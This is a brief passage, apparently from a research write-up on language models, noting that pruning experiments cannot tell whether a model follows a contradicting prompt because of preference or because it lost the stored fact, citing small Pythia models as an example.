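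Pruning also doesn't show which answer a model would give if the prompt contradicted a stored fact. A pruned model might follow a false statement more often only because it had lost the true answer, just as the small Pythia models had no stored author's name to conflict with the one in the prompt.
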